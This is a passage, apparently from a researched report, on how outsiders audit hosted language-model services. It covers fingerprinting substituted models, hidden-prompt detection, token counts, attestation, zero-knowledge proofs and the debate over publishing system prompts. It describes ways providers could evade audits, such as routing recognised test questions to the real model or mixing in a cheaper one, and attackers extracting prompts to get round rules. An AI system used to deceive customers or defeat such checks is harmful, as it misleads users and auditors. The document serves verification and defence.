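| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek Chat | A | DeepSeek V3, March version |
| DeepSeek Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek Chat |

Some of these matches look like fraud. On service A, for example, DeepSeek Reasoner matched a model that doesn't reason before answering, and its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was 38.89 points below the official score.

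Other matches are harder to believe. A reseller gains nothing by delivering GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5 mini, so that match may well be an error. The two GLM-4-9B matches are also doubtful, because those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%. A model that small is very unlikely to have written those answers, so either the services were switching between models or the fingerprint was wrong.

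Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint was right on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its thinking switched off or sharply reduced. If so, customers got the model they paid for, and a test of its identity would not have detected the change in its settings.

The team also tested its methods on endpoints it had set up itself. Among endpoints that served the model they claimed to serve, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% and MET wrongly flagged 4.67%. MET also missed 18.67% of the substitutions. The team does not mention adding system prompts in this test, although real providers often add them.

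### Why a hidden prompt looks like a different model

Suppose an honest provider serves the real model but puts "You are a friendly assistant" before every request. The auditor, who doesn't know about this line, ends up comparing two different things:

P(answer | question) and P(answer | question, hidden prompt)

These distributions differ even though the weights are identical. A test like MET is especially sensitive to the difference because it compares answers position by position. If the friendly version starts with "Sure!", every later word shifts out of line with the reference.

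*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem and proposed a test that largely avoids it. The test compares which tools a model chooses, not how it words its answers. In one task, the model is told to send a greeting and can use Gmail, Outlook or a generic mail tool, listed in random order with matching descriptions. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a change of tone rarely affects them. The full test runs 20 tasks 50 times each and compares the choices using MMD and a permutation test.

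AgentProv and MET both told apart all 630 pairs that can be formed from 36 open models, so the newer AgentProv is no better at this basic task. Their results differed when the researchers added a system message to five models without changing the weights. The table shows how many of the five each method wrongly reported as a different model. RUT, another test of wording, ranks each answer by the probability the reference model assigns to it.

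| Added system message | MET | RUT | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 15 | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) |

The 7% is a rough figure, because one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate of around 30%, and all five models were very small. When the researchers added the kind of prompt that agent software uses, AgentProv wrongly flagged two of six models. MET's rate is still clearly higher, so some of the endpoints that failed in audits of real services may simply have had a system prompt.

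These are false alarms only if the goal is to identify which model is running. MET correctly detected that something had changed. That result is useful to a user who cares about the whole configuration, and more useful when paired with a test that mostly ignores prompts.

| Test of wording | Test of tool choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | The same model, with no large change in instructions |
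| Difference | No difference | The same model under other instructions or settings |
| Difference | Difference | Another model, or instructions that change a great deal |

Wang and colleagues ran the tests on nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. MET flagged a difference at eight of them and AgentProv at two. By this reading, at least six probably served the right model with something added or adjusted, though nobody outside the providers knows whether that is correct.

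### Facts as a fingerprint

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, limit the effect of hidden prompts by testing a model's factual recall. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. KBF uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers consistently, sometimes wrongly, and other models often answer differently. The auditor collects a few hundred of these questions, measures how often the official model contradicts its own earlier answers, and checks whether the service contradicts them significantly more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted its earlier answers on 1.3% of its questions, while one reseller's version contradicted them on 43.8%. In controlled tests, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model came from the same or a lower price tier. In 30 trials with varying role prompts, temperatures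 and retrieved text, KBF raised no false alarms and MET raised 29. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready. KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and six of the seven were selling Claude models.

Both teams compared rival methods with their own, so their results call for some caution, but they agree that added prompts make MET much less reliable. Both new tests would probably miss a harmful line in a system prompt, because they are designed to be unaffected by such lines.

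A provider can also try to evade the tests. If it serves the real model for half of all requests and a cheaper one for the rest, AgentProv may find no difference. An extended version of KBF, which asks each batch of questions twice, caught such mixtures 95% of the time only when the substitute handled a large enough share of requests, and that minimum ranged from 15% to 55%. A provider that recognises the test questions can send those to the real model, so auditors need to keep writing new ones. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes fingerprinting and equality tests as inferential, meaning that they gather evidence about the model from outside but don't prove what ran. Verifiable computation aims to close that gap by having the provider supply a mathematical proof of its work, so it needs the provider's cooperation.

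A method published in October 2026 also requires some cooperation. It uses the reasoning summaries that some services show with their answers. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of words. A small add-on, active only while the model writes its summary, makes those words slightly more common, and the auditor later counts them. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. Detection fell to 79% when the summaries were translated into another language and back. The main tests used only four small open models. The method verifies only the summary, so a provider could have the right model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

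### Counting the added tokens

With an open model, auditors can do more with token counts than watch them for changes. Say an auditor sends "Hi" to a service. The model's public software shows that the message should come to 12 tokens, including the markers that the chat format adds, but the service reports 37. The difference is

37 − 12 = 25

The auditor then sends a longer message that should be 40 tokens, and the service reports 65. The excess is again 25, so the service is probably adding the same text each time. If the excess had grown with the message, a different way of splitting text into tokens would have been a better explanation.

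The 12 and the 40 are invented, but Wang and colleagues found real discrepancies when they checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter. Of these, 44% reported token counts that didn't fit the model's official format. Some counts were too low and others varied between identical calls. Nine endpoints had a constant excess, which the researchers always treat as a sign of a hidden prompt. For five of the nine, though, the excess was a single token, which is too short for a useful instruction and could easily be an extra formatting mark. A Llama 3.2 3B endpoint had an excess of 25 tokens, enough for a sentence or two.

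The count doesn't reveal the sentence's meaning, since "Always recommend contacting a regulator" and "Never recommend contacting a regulator" are about the same length. The provider also reports the count itself, so it can exclude its own text or inflate the count and the bill without adding any text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that tests based only on a model's visible output can't detect such inflation.

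Token counts can also reveal missing text. When Gao and colleagues prepared their reference answers, the standard format for Llama 3.1 included the current date. The token counts from the commercial services instead matched an older format without the date, so the researchers switched to that one. Without this check, they might have mistaken a missing date for a changed model.

For closed models such as Claude, outsiders usually don't know the exact format and can't calculate what the count should be.

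### Testing for a known prompt, or for any change

An auditor who already has a candidate prompt can use a better test than counting tokens. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* describes Prompt Detective, which tests statistically whether a third party's model is using a given system prompt. Like the other tests, it compares two groups of answers, but here the groups may differ in the prompt that produced them. A company could use it when it suspects a competitor of copying its prompt.

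In principle, the same idea could check a published prompt. An auditor could run Claude Opus 5 through the API with the system prompt Anthropic publishes and compare its answers with those on claude.ai. Close agreement would suggest that the published text is the main influence on the answers. A difference would be hard to interpret, because the published text leaves out the tool descriptions, which alone could change the wording. This test can support or cast doubt on a prompt the auditor already has, but it can't reveal one the auditor hasn't seen.

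Other tests check for any change by comparing a service with its own earlier behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) relies on the candidate-token probabilities that some APIs return with the answer. With these, a one-token prompt and a one-token reply are enough to detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues need only the replies in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They search for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the model's first choice. At a low temperature, even a tiny change in the tokens' scores breaks the tie, so the replies shift noticeably. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones.

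A developer running a check like this every day might have caught OpenAI's change to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, which kept the model's name the same. The check would have given the date of the change but not the cause, since new weights, a new system prompt and new server software can all shift the replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* attributes the lack of outside monitoring to the cost of earlier methods, but newer methods are cheap enough that cost is no longer much of a reason to go without it.

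### Does the model obey instructions the user can see?

Users can't read most of the context, but they know the part they wrote. Most chat products let people save custom instructions, such as "keep answers short", that apply to every conversation. The model may not follow these instructions, and Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, built an automated auditor to look for such failures.

They started with 115 custom instructions and prompts that people had shared on Reddit and kept the 65 about how to find or present information. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 Mini read each instruction, held conversations with GPT-5 Chat that might lead the model to break the instruction, and flagged any apparent failure. The agent started an average of 2.26 conversations per instruction.

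The agent flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. Two people reviewed the flagged conversations. Both confirmed a violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. Their agreement was only fair (Cohen's κ = 0.38), so even people who can see both the instruction and the answer often disagree about whether the model complied. The share of flagged instructions therefore reflects the auditing agent's judgments more than GPT-5 Chat's compliance.

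The confirmed failures often involved complicated rules. One user wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, but the model sometimes answered the questions in parentheses in full too. Other flags came from conflicts that the agent had created. In one case, it asked for three paragraphs from a model instructed to be concise, and the model wrote them. In another, it asked a model instructed to use Australian spelling to reproduce American spellings exactly, and the model did. Most users would probably want the model to follow the latest request in both cases.

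Clark and colleagues used an API to give GPT-5 Chat each custom instruction as its system prompt. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's own system message also applies and ranks above anything the user writes. A ChatGPT user whose custom instruction fails can't easily tell whether the model lost track of it or followed a hidden instruction that contradicts it.

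## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove which instructions ran?

Outside tests can suggest that a service has a hidden prompt, but they can't establish which prompt was used for a particular answer. Cryptography and secure hardware can provide stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. For example, a customer of the travel insurer whose chatbot stopped mentioning the four-hour condition after someone edited its system prompt wants proof of which prompt produced an answer, but the insurer wants to keep the prompt private.

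### Committing to a prompt

The insurer could start by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint of the prompt that stops it from changing the text later without anyone noticing. *IMMACULATE* gives a common recipe:

c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Here *m* is the prompt, *r* is a long random number that the insurer keeps secret, and ‖ joins the two. The insurer publishes only *c*. In a dispute, it shows *m* and *r* to an auditor, who recomputes *c*.

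*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about the prompt. The random number ensures this by stopping people from testing guesses against the fingerprint, as they could with a short memory. The commitment must also be binding, meaning that the insurer can't find a second prompt that fits the same *c*.

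An opened commitment proves that the text existed when the insurer published *c*. It doesn't prove that the chatbot used that text, so a dishonest insurer could commit to a helpful prompt and run a different one. The insurer could also publish commitments to several prompts and open whichever suits it, unless each new commitment clearly replaces the last. It could also refuse to open any of them.

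### Signing the request and the answer

A digital signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. AEX, the protocol Guan proposed in March 2026, uses signatures to tie an answer to a request. It works with existing APIs and adds one field, "attestation", to the request and the answer.

The developer's software computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the request, called a request commitment, optionally including a random number to prevent reuse. The service computes the same fingerprint from the request it received and another from its answer, then signs both. The developer's software recomputes the two fingerprints and checks the signature. If a reseller changed the request or the answer, the recomputed fingerprints won't match the signed ones.

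Some intermediaries have good reasons to add fields, such as a tracking number, so the developer chooses what the commitment covers. It can cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, AEX also records which of the chosen fields were absent. Suppose a developer chooses the model, messages, temperature and tools, but sends only the model and messages. The commitment then records that the request had no temperature setting and no tools, so the check fails if a reseller inserts a list of tools.

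Other intermediaries are allowed to rewrite the request itself, for example to add a company's policy text. Each of them signs a receipt containing the request's fingerprints from before and after the change. The receipts have to form an unbroken chain from the developer's request to the one the service carried out. The developer can then see who changed the request, but can't recover the added text from a fingerprint. To read it, the developer would have to ask for the rewritten request and check it against the fingerprint in the receipt.

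Guan states that AEX does not prove the "absence of hidden prompts, hidden retrieval, or hidden policy systems". AEX also doesn't prove which model weights ran. OpenAI could sign a developer's request, add its own system message afterwards, and still pass every check. The signed statement can also be false, as a signed log entry can.

AEX would be more useful against the resellers that sell one model under another's name. A reseller that passed off a small model as GPT-5 couldn't produce OpenAI's signature. But OpenAI would have to offer signatures, and customers would have to insist on OpenAI's, because the reseller could sign the answers itself. In Guan's prototype, which ran on one computer with a simulated provider, median checking times were about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

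A company that builds on somebody else's model can get similar evidence without the model provider's help. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses Web Proofs, which are notarised records of the encrypted connection to an API. A public document describes the agent's configuration, and the proof shows that what the company sent and received fits that description. The company can keep its prompt private. Requests made this way typically took less than three times as long as direct ones.

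With a Web Proof, the insurer could show that its software had sent the committed prompt to the model's API. But Grigor and colleagues assume the API provider is honest, so the proof doesn't cover anything the provider adds. The insurer could also request several answers and show the customer only the one it liked.

### Attesting the software

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or change. When a program starts inside it, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, called a measurement. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, called an attestation, using a key that traces back to the chip maker or cloud company. Anyone with the program's source code can build their own copy, compute its measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation.

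*Trust, but verify* (2025) objects that even if a TEE contains a particular model, users can't tell whether that model is answering their requests. Attestation alone can't rule this out, since a provider could keep the attested program in the TEE and answer from another machine. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard remedy in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. The program includes its connection's public key in the attestation, along with a fresh random number from the user. Only the program in the TEE has the matching secret key, so a user whose connection uses that key pair is talking to the attested program.

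Their system, AEGIS, applies this to routers, services that pass requests on to several model providers. The user's software sends nothing until it has checked the attestation, and the program in the TEE passes the request on unchanged, so the router can't add instructions. The trusted path is only 851 lines of code, and the router adds about six milliseconds per request. But the model provider is outside the TEE and is assumed to be honest.

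Xie and colleagues also warn that an attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. They planted ten faults in their program to test whether two AI coding agents could do this. One agent found eight and the other found all ten.

Hardware attestation may not cover the system prompt, because a program can load the prompt from a file after the hardware has measured the program. A provider could then change the prompt without affecting the attestation. To cover the prompt, the program has to include the prompt's fingerprint in the attestation.

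### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove that a public guardrail ran, without revealing the agent's system prompt. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or actions. The system uses late loading to keep the agent private.

The guardrail is part of an open-source wrapper, *f*, which the developer runs in a TEE. The hardware measures *f*, and only then does *f* load the private agent as a secret input, *s*. When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces the response *r*:

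r = f(x, s)

d = Hash(x, r)

The TEE then signs a fresh attestation containing the measurement of *f* and the fingerprint *d*. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published code, and recomputes *d* from the message and the response. If all three checks pass, the response came from that wrapper.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. When they changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the attestation or the response, the checks detected the change every time. The table gives average times and the hourly price of the servers they compared.

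| Step | In the TEE | Without a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s |
| Response, content safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s |
| Fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s |
| Response, fact-checking test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s |
| Creating the attestation | 0.10 s | Not needed |
| Checking the attestation | 0.005 s | Not needed |
| Server, per hour | $0.192 | $0.0104 |

The extra delay is tolerable for a chatbot. The server costs about 18 times as much, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the TEE's memory, but at 19 cents an hour it is still cheap for a business.

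Jin and colleagues insist that a proof of guardrail doesn't prove safety. The content safety guardrail they tested caught only 54% of unsafe material. Because its code is public, a malicious developer can also practise getting past it. A flaw in the wrapper might let the private agent run commands inside the TEE and avoid the guardrail. To reduce that risk, they suggest letting the developer load only prompt text, which the machine can't execute as a program.

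The model also ran outside the TEE. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an external API, so the attestation covers only what the wrapper sent and what it did with the reply. A user still has to trust the provider about everything that happened between the request and the reply.

### Proving a property of a secret prompt

The same design could prove something about a prompt without revealing it, though Jin and colleagues tested only guardrails. The secret input *s* would be the system prompt, and the public wrapper would include a test, *T*. For each message, the wrapper would run the test on the prompt, send the prompt and the message to the model, and put this fingerprint in the attestation:

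d = Hash(x, r, c, T(s))

Here *c* is the developer's commitment to the prompt. The user would receive *c* and the test result with the answer, and could check both against *d*. If the developer changed the prompt, *c* would change too.

The value of the proof depends on the test. A test that rejects any prompt containing the word "regulator" would catch WhatsApp's hidden note about regulators but miss a note to "handle every privacy complaint internally". Requiring a sentence such as "Always disclose you are AI when asked" isn't much better, because a later line in the prompt can override it, as Gausen and colleagues found.

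A better test might examine the model's behaviour. The wrapper could ask the model 50 questions about privacy complaints with the secret prompt in place, and count how many answers mention a regulator. The developer shouldn't know the questions in advance, or they could write a prompt that produces good answers only to those. The wrapper could draw the questions at random from a large collection.

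Users shouldn't be able to choose the tests freely either. Each yes-or-no result reveals a little about the prompt, and 20 well-chosen questions can single out one prompt from about a million candidates (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A fixed list of tests would avoid this.

The test would also miss instructions that arrive later, such as notes in a retrieved help page. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted system can prove that data came from a particular website, but not that the data are correct. Such a system could prove that a chatbot's text came from WhatsApp's help pages without revealing that the pages contained hidden notes.

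### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp already uses attestation for some AI features, such as message summaries. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) describes how messages go to models running in TEEs so that Meta can't read them. Before sending anything, the app checks an attestation and confirms that the software's fingerprints are signed by Cloudflare, an outside company that keeps a log of them.

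This log has a separate category for system prompts. The TEE loads a prompt only after checking it against the log, and the attestation includes the evidence. The app can also show users a report with the evidence for a particular interaction. Outsiders can ask Cloudflare for the latest entries and when Meta submitted them, so they could find out when Meta registered a new prompt.

But they can't read it. Meta releases the service's programs to eligible researchers but classifies system prompts and models as private. Its published measurements therefore prove that the TEE loaded a registered prompt but don't reveal the prompt's instructions. Meta could register a prompt that favours its own interests, and the check would still succeed.

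A few outsiders have read the prompts. The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days examining the summary feature for *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). The feature used one prompt for long conversations, one for short ones, and one for a second model that checked the summaries against Meta's standards. The reviewers judged all three suitable for their tasks. Meta may well have changed the prompts since then, and readers of the log can't tell whether a later version is suitable.

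The review also shows how attestation can fail in practice. At first, the app didn't check how old a signed software image was, so an attacker could have kept using an old version with known weaknesses because its signature was still valid. Meta fixed the problem, and its signatures now have expiry dates.

The security firm Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software images to confirm their fingerprints, and that the system didn't enforce the log's categories. It rated both problems high severity. It also found a less serious problem, that the fingerprints of private items (which include prompts) didn't capture how the files were arranged. Meta's current white paper requires every item to belong to a trusted category.

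Users still have to trust several companies. AMD and NVIDIA make the chips, and Bakos Lang and colleagues describe the record of these technologies as imperfect. Cloudflare's log is a simple list, so outsiders can't check mathematically that nobody has removed or rewritten an entry, as they could with a Merkle tree. Cloudflare also works under contract to Meta, not WhatsApp's users, and the reviewers conclude that its main reason not to help Meta cheat is the damage to its reputation if it were caught.

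### Proving the computation

With verifiable computation, checking the provider's proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also hides secret inputs, such as the prompt or the model's weights. But generating these proofs is slow. *Trust, but verify* cites a 2024 system that needed 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

*IMMACULATE* saves money by checking only a small sample of answers. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and keeps a small record of the scores behind each answer. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, and reveals who they are only after receiving the answers. The provider must then prove how far its recorded scores were from those of the committed model. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches only 1% of the bad answers. The chance of catching it at least once in 3,000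 audits is

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In experiments, the test caught at least 42% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but as few as 1.3% of those from the right model at reduced precision. Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less. Proving a single answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, which is practical only because audits are so rare. The prototype also ran this step in a TEE, so as tested, it still depends on trusted hardware. *IMMACULATE* tries to detect model substitution, reduced precision and inflated token bills, but not hidden prompts.

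*FlashProve-Next*, published in November by the independent researcher Liang Song (2026), describes a proof system that covers hidden prompts. The provider publishes a single commitment, called model_id, to the model's weights, its hidden prompts, the rules for inserting text and the rule for choosing each token. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. It shows that the provider has a record of a computation that matches the commitment and leads from the request to the answer.

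The context in that record has to follow the committed rules, so the provider can't secretly change or add to the system prompt. If xAI had used such a system in July 2025, the update that added old instructions to Grok would have required a new model_id, or the proofs would have failed. Users would have known about the change, but not what the new text contained.

To limit overhead, the proof checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens in an answer, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% multiplies the proof's overhead by about 6.6. The first version also doesn't cover material from other models, such as outside filters, reasoning summaries and the compaction of long conversations. A provider can also commit to a small model and sell it under a famous name, because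 the proof ties an answer to the committed weights and not to the advertised name.

The system is also slow. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song has used a computer to check important parts of the argument that cheating is hard, but hasn't yet proved that the faster version of the system keeps the prompt secret.

The table compares what each method can establish about a system prompt, assuming that the cryptography and any trusted hardware work as intended.

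| Method | The text existed | The text was used | Nothing else was added | The named model ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published commitment | Yes, once opened | No | No | No |
| AEX | Yes, if it was in the request | Only if the signer is honest | No | No |
| Web Proofs | Yes | It reached the model's API | No | No |
| Proof-of-Guardrail, adapted to prompts | Yes | The wrapper sent it to the model | Not by the wrapper, but the model's provider could add text | Not if the model is outside the TEE |
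| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Yes, as a fingerprint | The TEE loaded it | Only as far as reviewers can check the software | A registered model, as a fingerprint |
| IMMACULATE | No | No | No | The committed model, for most requests |
| FlashProve-Next | Yes, as a fingerprint | Yes | Yes, apart from what the committed rules allow | The committed model, within the tolerance |

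## Should system prompts be public, and what does the law require?

Most cryptographic checks on a hidden prompt need the provider's cooperation, and a company that benefits from secrecy has little reason to cooperate unless customers demand it or the law requires it. Some people want the law to make companies publish their prompts, while others think companies have good reasons to keep them private.

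### The case for publication

*Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, responds to the incident in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". It argues that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a model. Training takes weeks or months, so an impulsive executive or a rogue employee will edit the prompt instead. If the prompt is public, everyone can see the edit and judge the company for it.

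Users noticed the Grok edit anyway because its effects were strange. The forecasters worry more about edits that nobody would notice, such as one that gradually steers people towards the owner's opinions or recommends a sponsor's drug to users who feel sad. In the Claude Code trial, for instance, no analyst suspected a hidden slant. Publishing system prompts would help most with edits of this kind.

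A company with a long-term plan to manipulate opinion could avoid prompt disclosure by training the bias into the model. The AI Futures Project therefore also wants companies to publish their behavioural specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. One specification might require a model always to obey the chief executive, while another might require it to follow the company's normal procedures and refuse anything unethical or illegal. The project's forecasters expect AI to become far more capable than people within five to ten years, when such an instruction could decide who holds power. Publishing the specification would give outsiders a chance to object before then.

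Even together, the two documents wouldn't explain everything a model does. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec, and ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a faulty reward in training that neither document would have revealed.

A dishonest company could publish one prompt and run another. The forecasters argue that ordinary corporate law already covers this. Car makers could also lie about emissions, and banks about deposits, but most companies are honest about most things because regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. The forecasters would add legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, so that an engineer told to train a model on a secret specification would have a reason to report it.

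This is a reasonable answer to fraud, but a published prompt can be incomplete without anyone lying. Anthropic's published prompts, for example, leave out the tool descriptions. The forecasters acknowledge in a footnote that the "white genocide" instruction may have come through a peripheral tool, in which case publishing the prompt wouldn't have exposed it. A publication law would therefore have to cover all the text a company adds to the context, including inserted instructions and tool descriptions.

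They also expect that a mandate in any large market would make companies transparent everywhere. That seems optimistic, because a prompt is easy to change and a company could use a different one in each country.

### What secrecy protects

Lin and colleagues want much more oversight of prompts, but they accept that secrecy is partly legitimate because it protects design choices and makes some attacks harder.

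The trade-secret argument is strongest for small companies. Anthropic has published its chat prompts since 2024, but this doesn't let competitors copy its models. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model may have little except its prompt, and a rival could copy the result of months of testing in a minute. Trade-secret law generally protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publishing the prompt would also end that protection. Many such prompts have leaked, but a leak doesn't give competitors permission to use them.

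Prompts can also contain a business's private information. Suppose the travel insurer tells its chatbot to offer up to £50 to customers who complain about a delay. Once that line is public, customers who complain will know to ask for £50. The insurer could limit payments in its own software, but the instruction would still be worth hiding.

The security argument against publishing system prompts is that people who know the exact wording of a rule can write requests that get around it. This argument applies to every company, including those with no trade secrets to protect.

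### OWASP's answer to the security argument

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to treat a system prompt as secret or rely on it to enforce security. Even without the exact wording, attackers can almost certainly work out many of the prompt's rules by sending messages and watching how the model responds.

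One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. The weakness is the bank's decision to rely on the model alone to enforce the limit, because an attacker may be able to get it to approve a larger transfer even without having read the prompt. If the bank's payment software rejected transfers above the limit, reading the prompt would not help the attacker. OWASP advises developers to keep passwords and permission structures out of prompts, check outputs with an independent system, and give each agent only the access it needs.

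OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of the top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 3 August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026), an article produced in partnership with OWASP, the new edition has a category called "hidden context exposure", which covers system prompts, developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. Developers should assume that attackers can discover all of this, and shouldn't rely on it as the only control over who may do what.

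This advice against relying on secrecy considerably weakens the security argument, but it is not a recommendation to publish prompts, and OWASP still treats exposure as a risk. In one of its scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then writes an attack to get past those rules. Some rules are also hard to move into ordinary software. Software can enforce a payment limit, but deciding whether a chemistry question is innocent takes judgement, and the model may be the best available means of deciding. In such cases, knowing the exact wording of the prompt could save an attacker some time.

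The AI Futures Project would let companies redact dangerous passages, such as a list of little-known bomb-making techniques, if they explain the redaction and have outside experts confirm that the hidden text contains nothing else. The same approach could protect the insurer's £50. It would work only if redactions were rare, since a company that could redact anything commercially sensitive might redact nearly everything.

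### Confidential review with a public certificate

Lin and colleagues propose that developers keep the whole prompt confidential but submit it to independent outside auditors before releasing a product. The auditors would check it for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. Prompts that met the standard would receive a certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a detailed report on how to fix them. The public would see only whether the product was certified.

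A certificate could be more useful than a published prompt to people who would never read 100,000 characters of instructions. It would also protect the start-up and the insurer. But a certificate applies to a particular text. xAI changed Grok's published prompt several times in ten days in July 2025, so an auditor who approved the first version would soon have been vouching for an outdated prompt. The auditor could publish a commitment to the approved text, and attestation could then show whether the product had loaded it. Without something like this, the certificate would show only that the company once had an acceptable prompt. Reviewing every edit would also slow down urgent fixes, and one of the main reasons companies use prompts is that they are easy to fix.

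Auditors would also have to pass or fail instructions that reasonable people disagree about. In Lin and colleagues' own audit, one grey-area passage told a model to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being", and another let users override the default behaviour at any time. Some users would want those features and others would avoid them. A certificate would hide that disagreement, whereas users could decide for themselves if the prompts were published.

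Lin and colleagues also mention a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1, and blame this partly on missing instructions. An auditor could have recommended an instruction against discounts. By OWASP's reasoning, the dealership should instead have made the chatbot unable to agree to any sale, and an auditor couldn't check that by reading only the prompt. Auditors would need supervision too. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that found auditing often lacks clear, enforceable standards.

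### What 109 users wanted

To learn what users wanted, Neumann and colleagues first sorted the contents of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style, and compliance and safety. They then ran an online survey that explained system prompts using real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and asked about benefits, risks, transparency and control. Of the 110 people who finished, the researchers excluded one who had answered entirely in French.

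About 68% definitely wanted some transparency and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives medical or financial advice. The other 11% didn't want it. The table gives the main results with a rough 95% range for each, calculated as

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/109)

where *p* is the share of participants.

| Answer | Share | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Want transparency, at least sometimes | 89.0% | 83–95% |
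| Definitely want transparency | 67.9% | 59–77% |
| Consider security risks a valid objection | 72.5% | 64–81% |
| Want some influence over the prompt | 78.9% | 71–87% |
| Want to edit the prompt without restrictions | 8.3% | 3–13% |

At least 67 of the 109 people must be in both the first and third rows, meaning they wanted transparency while also accepting that it carries security risks. They had less sympathy for companies' concerns about their brands and legal liability. One participant could see a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine".

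People who wanted transparency didn't always want the full text. Across all the moments when a product might show its prompt, 27.0% of the choices were for the complete prompt and 22.8% were for a summary. People most often wanted this information when they first used a product (59.8%), after an update, or whenever they opened the settings (54.6% each).

When participants chose particular topics to see, they most often picked compliance and safety (20.5%) and response quality (20.2%), and least often picked technical instructions about tools and operation (7.6%). But a tool description can contain the rules for ending a conversation, so this last category may include instructions that users would want to know about.

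The questions about control covered how and when people wanted to influence a prompt, and the answers weren't broken down by topic. The most popular choice was to set preferences without writing the prompt (20.2%), followed by choosing from ready-made options (14.7%). Participants were least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role or identity, and most comfortable with those on compliance and safety.

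The ranges in the table account only for random sampling error and assume that the participants were a random sample of users, which they weren't. All of them answered in English, about 91% used AI at least weekly, and on average they rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100. They had also just read an explanation of system prompts, and they could support transparency without giving anything up. The survey is good evidence that most people like these participants would welcome some disclosure, but much weaker evidence about users in other countries or about how many people would open the prompt. Neumann and colleagues point out that most users never change a product's default settings.

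### Selling language models to the US government

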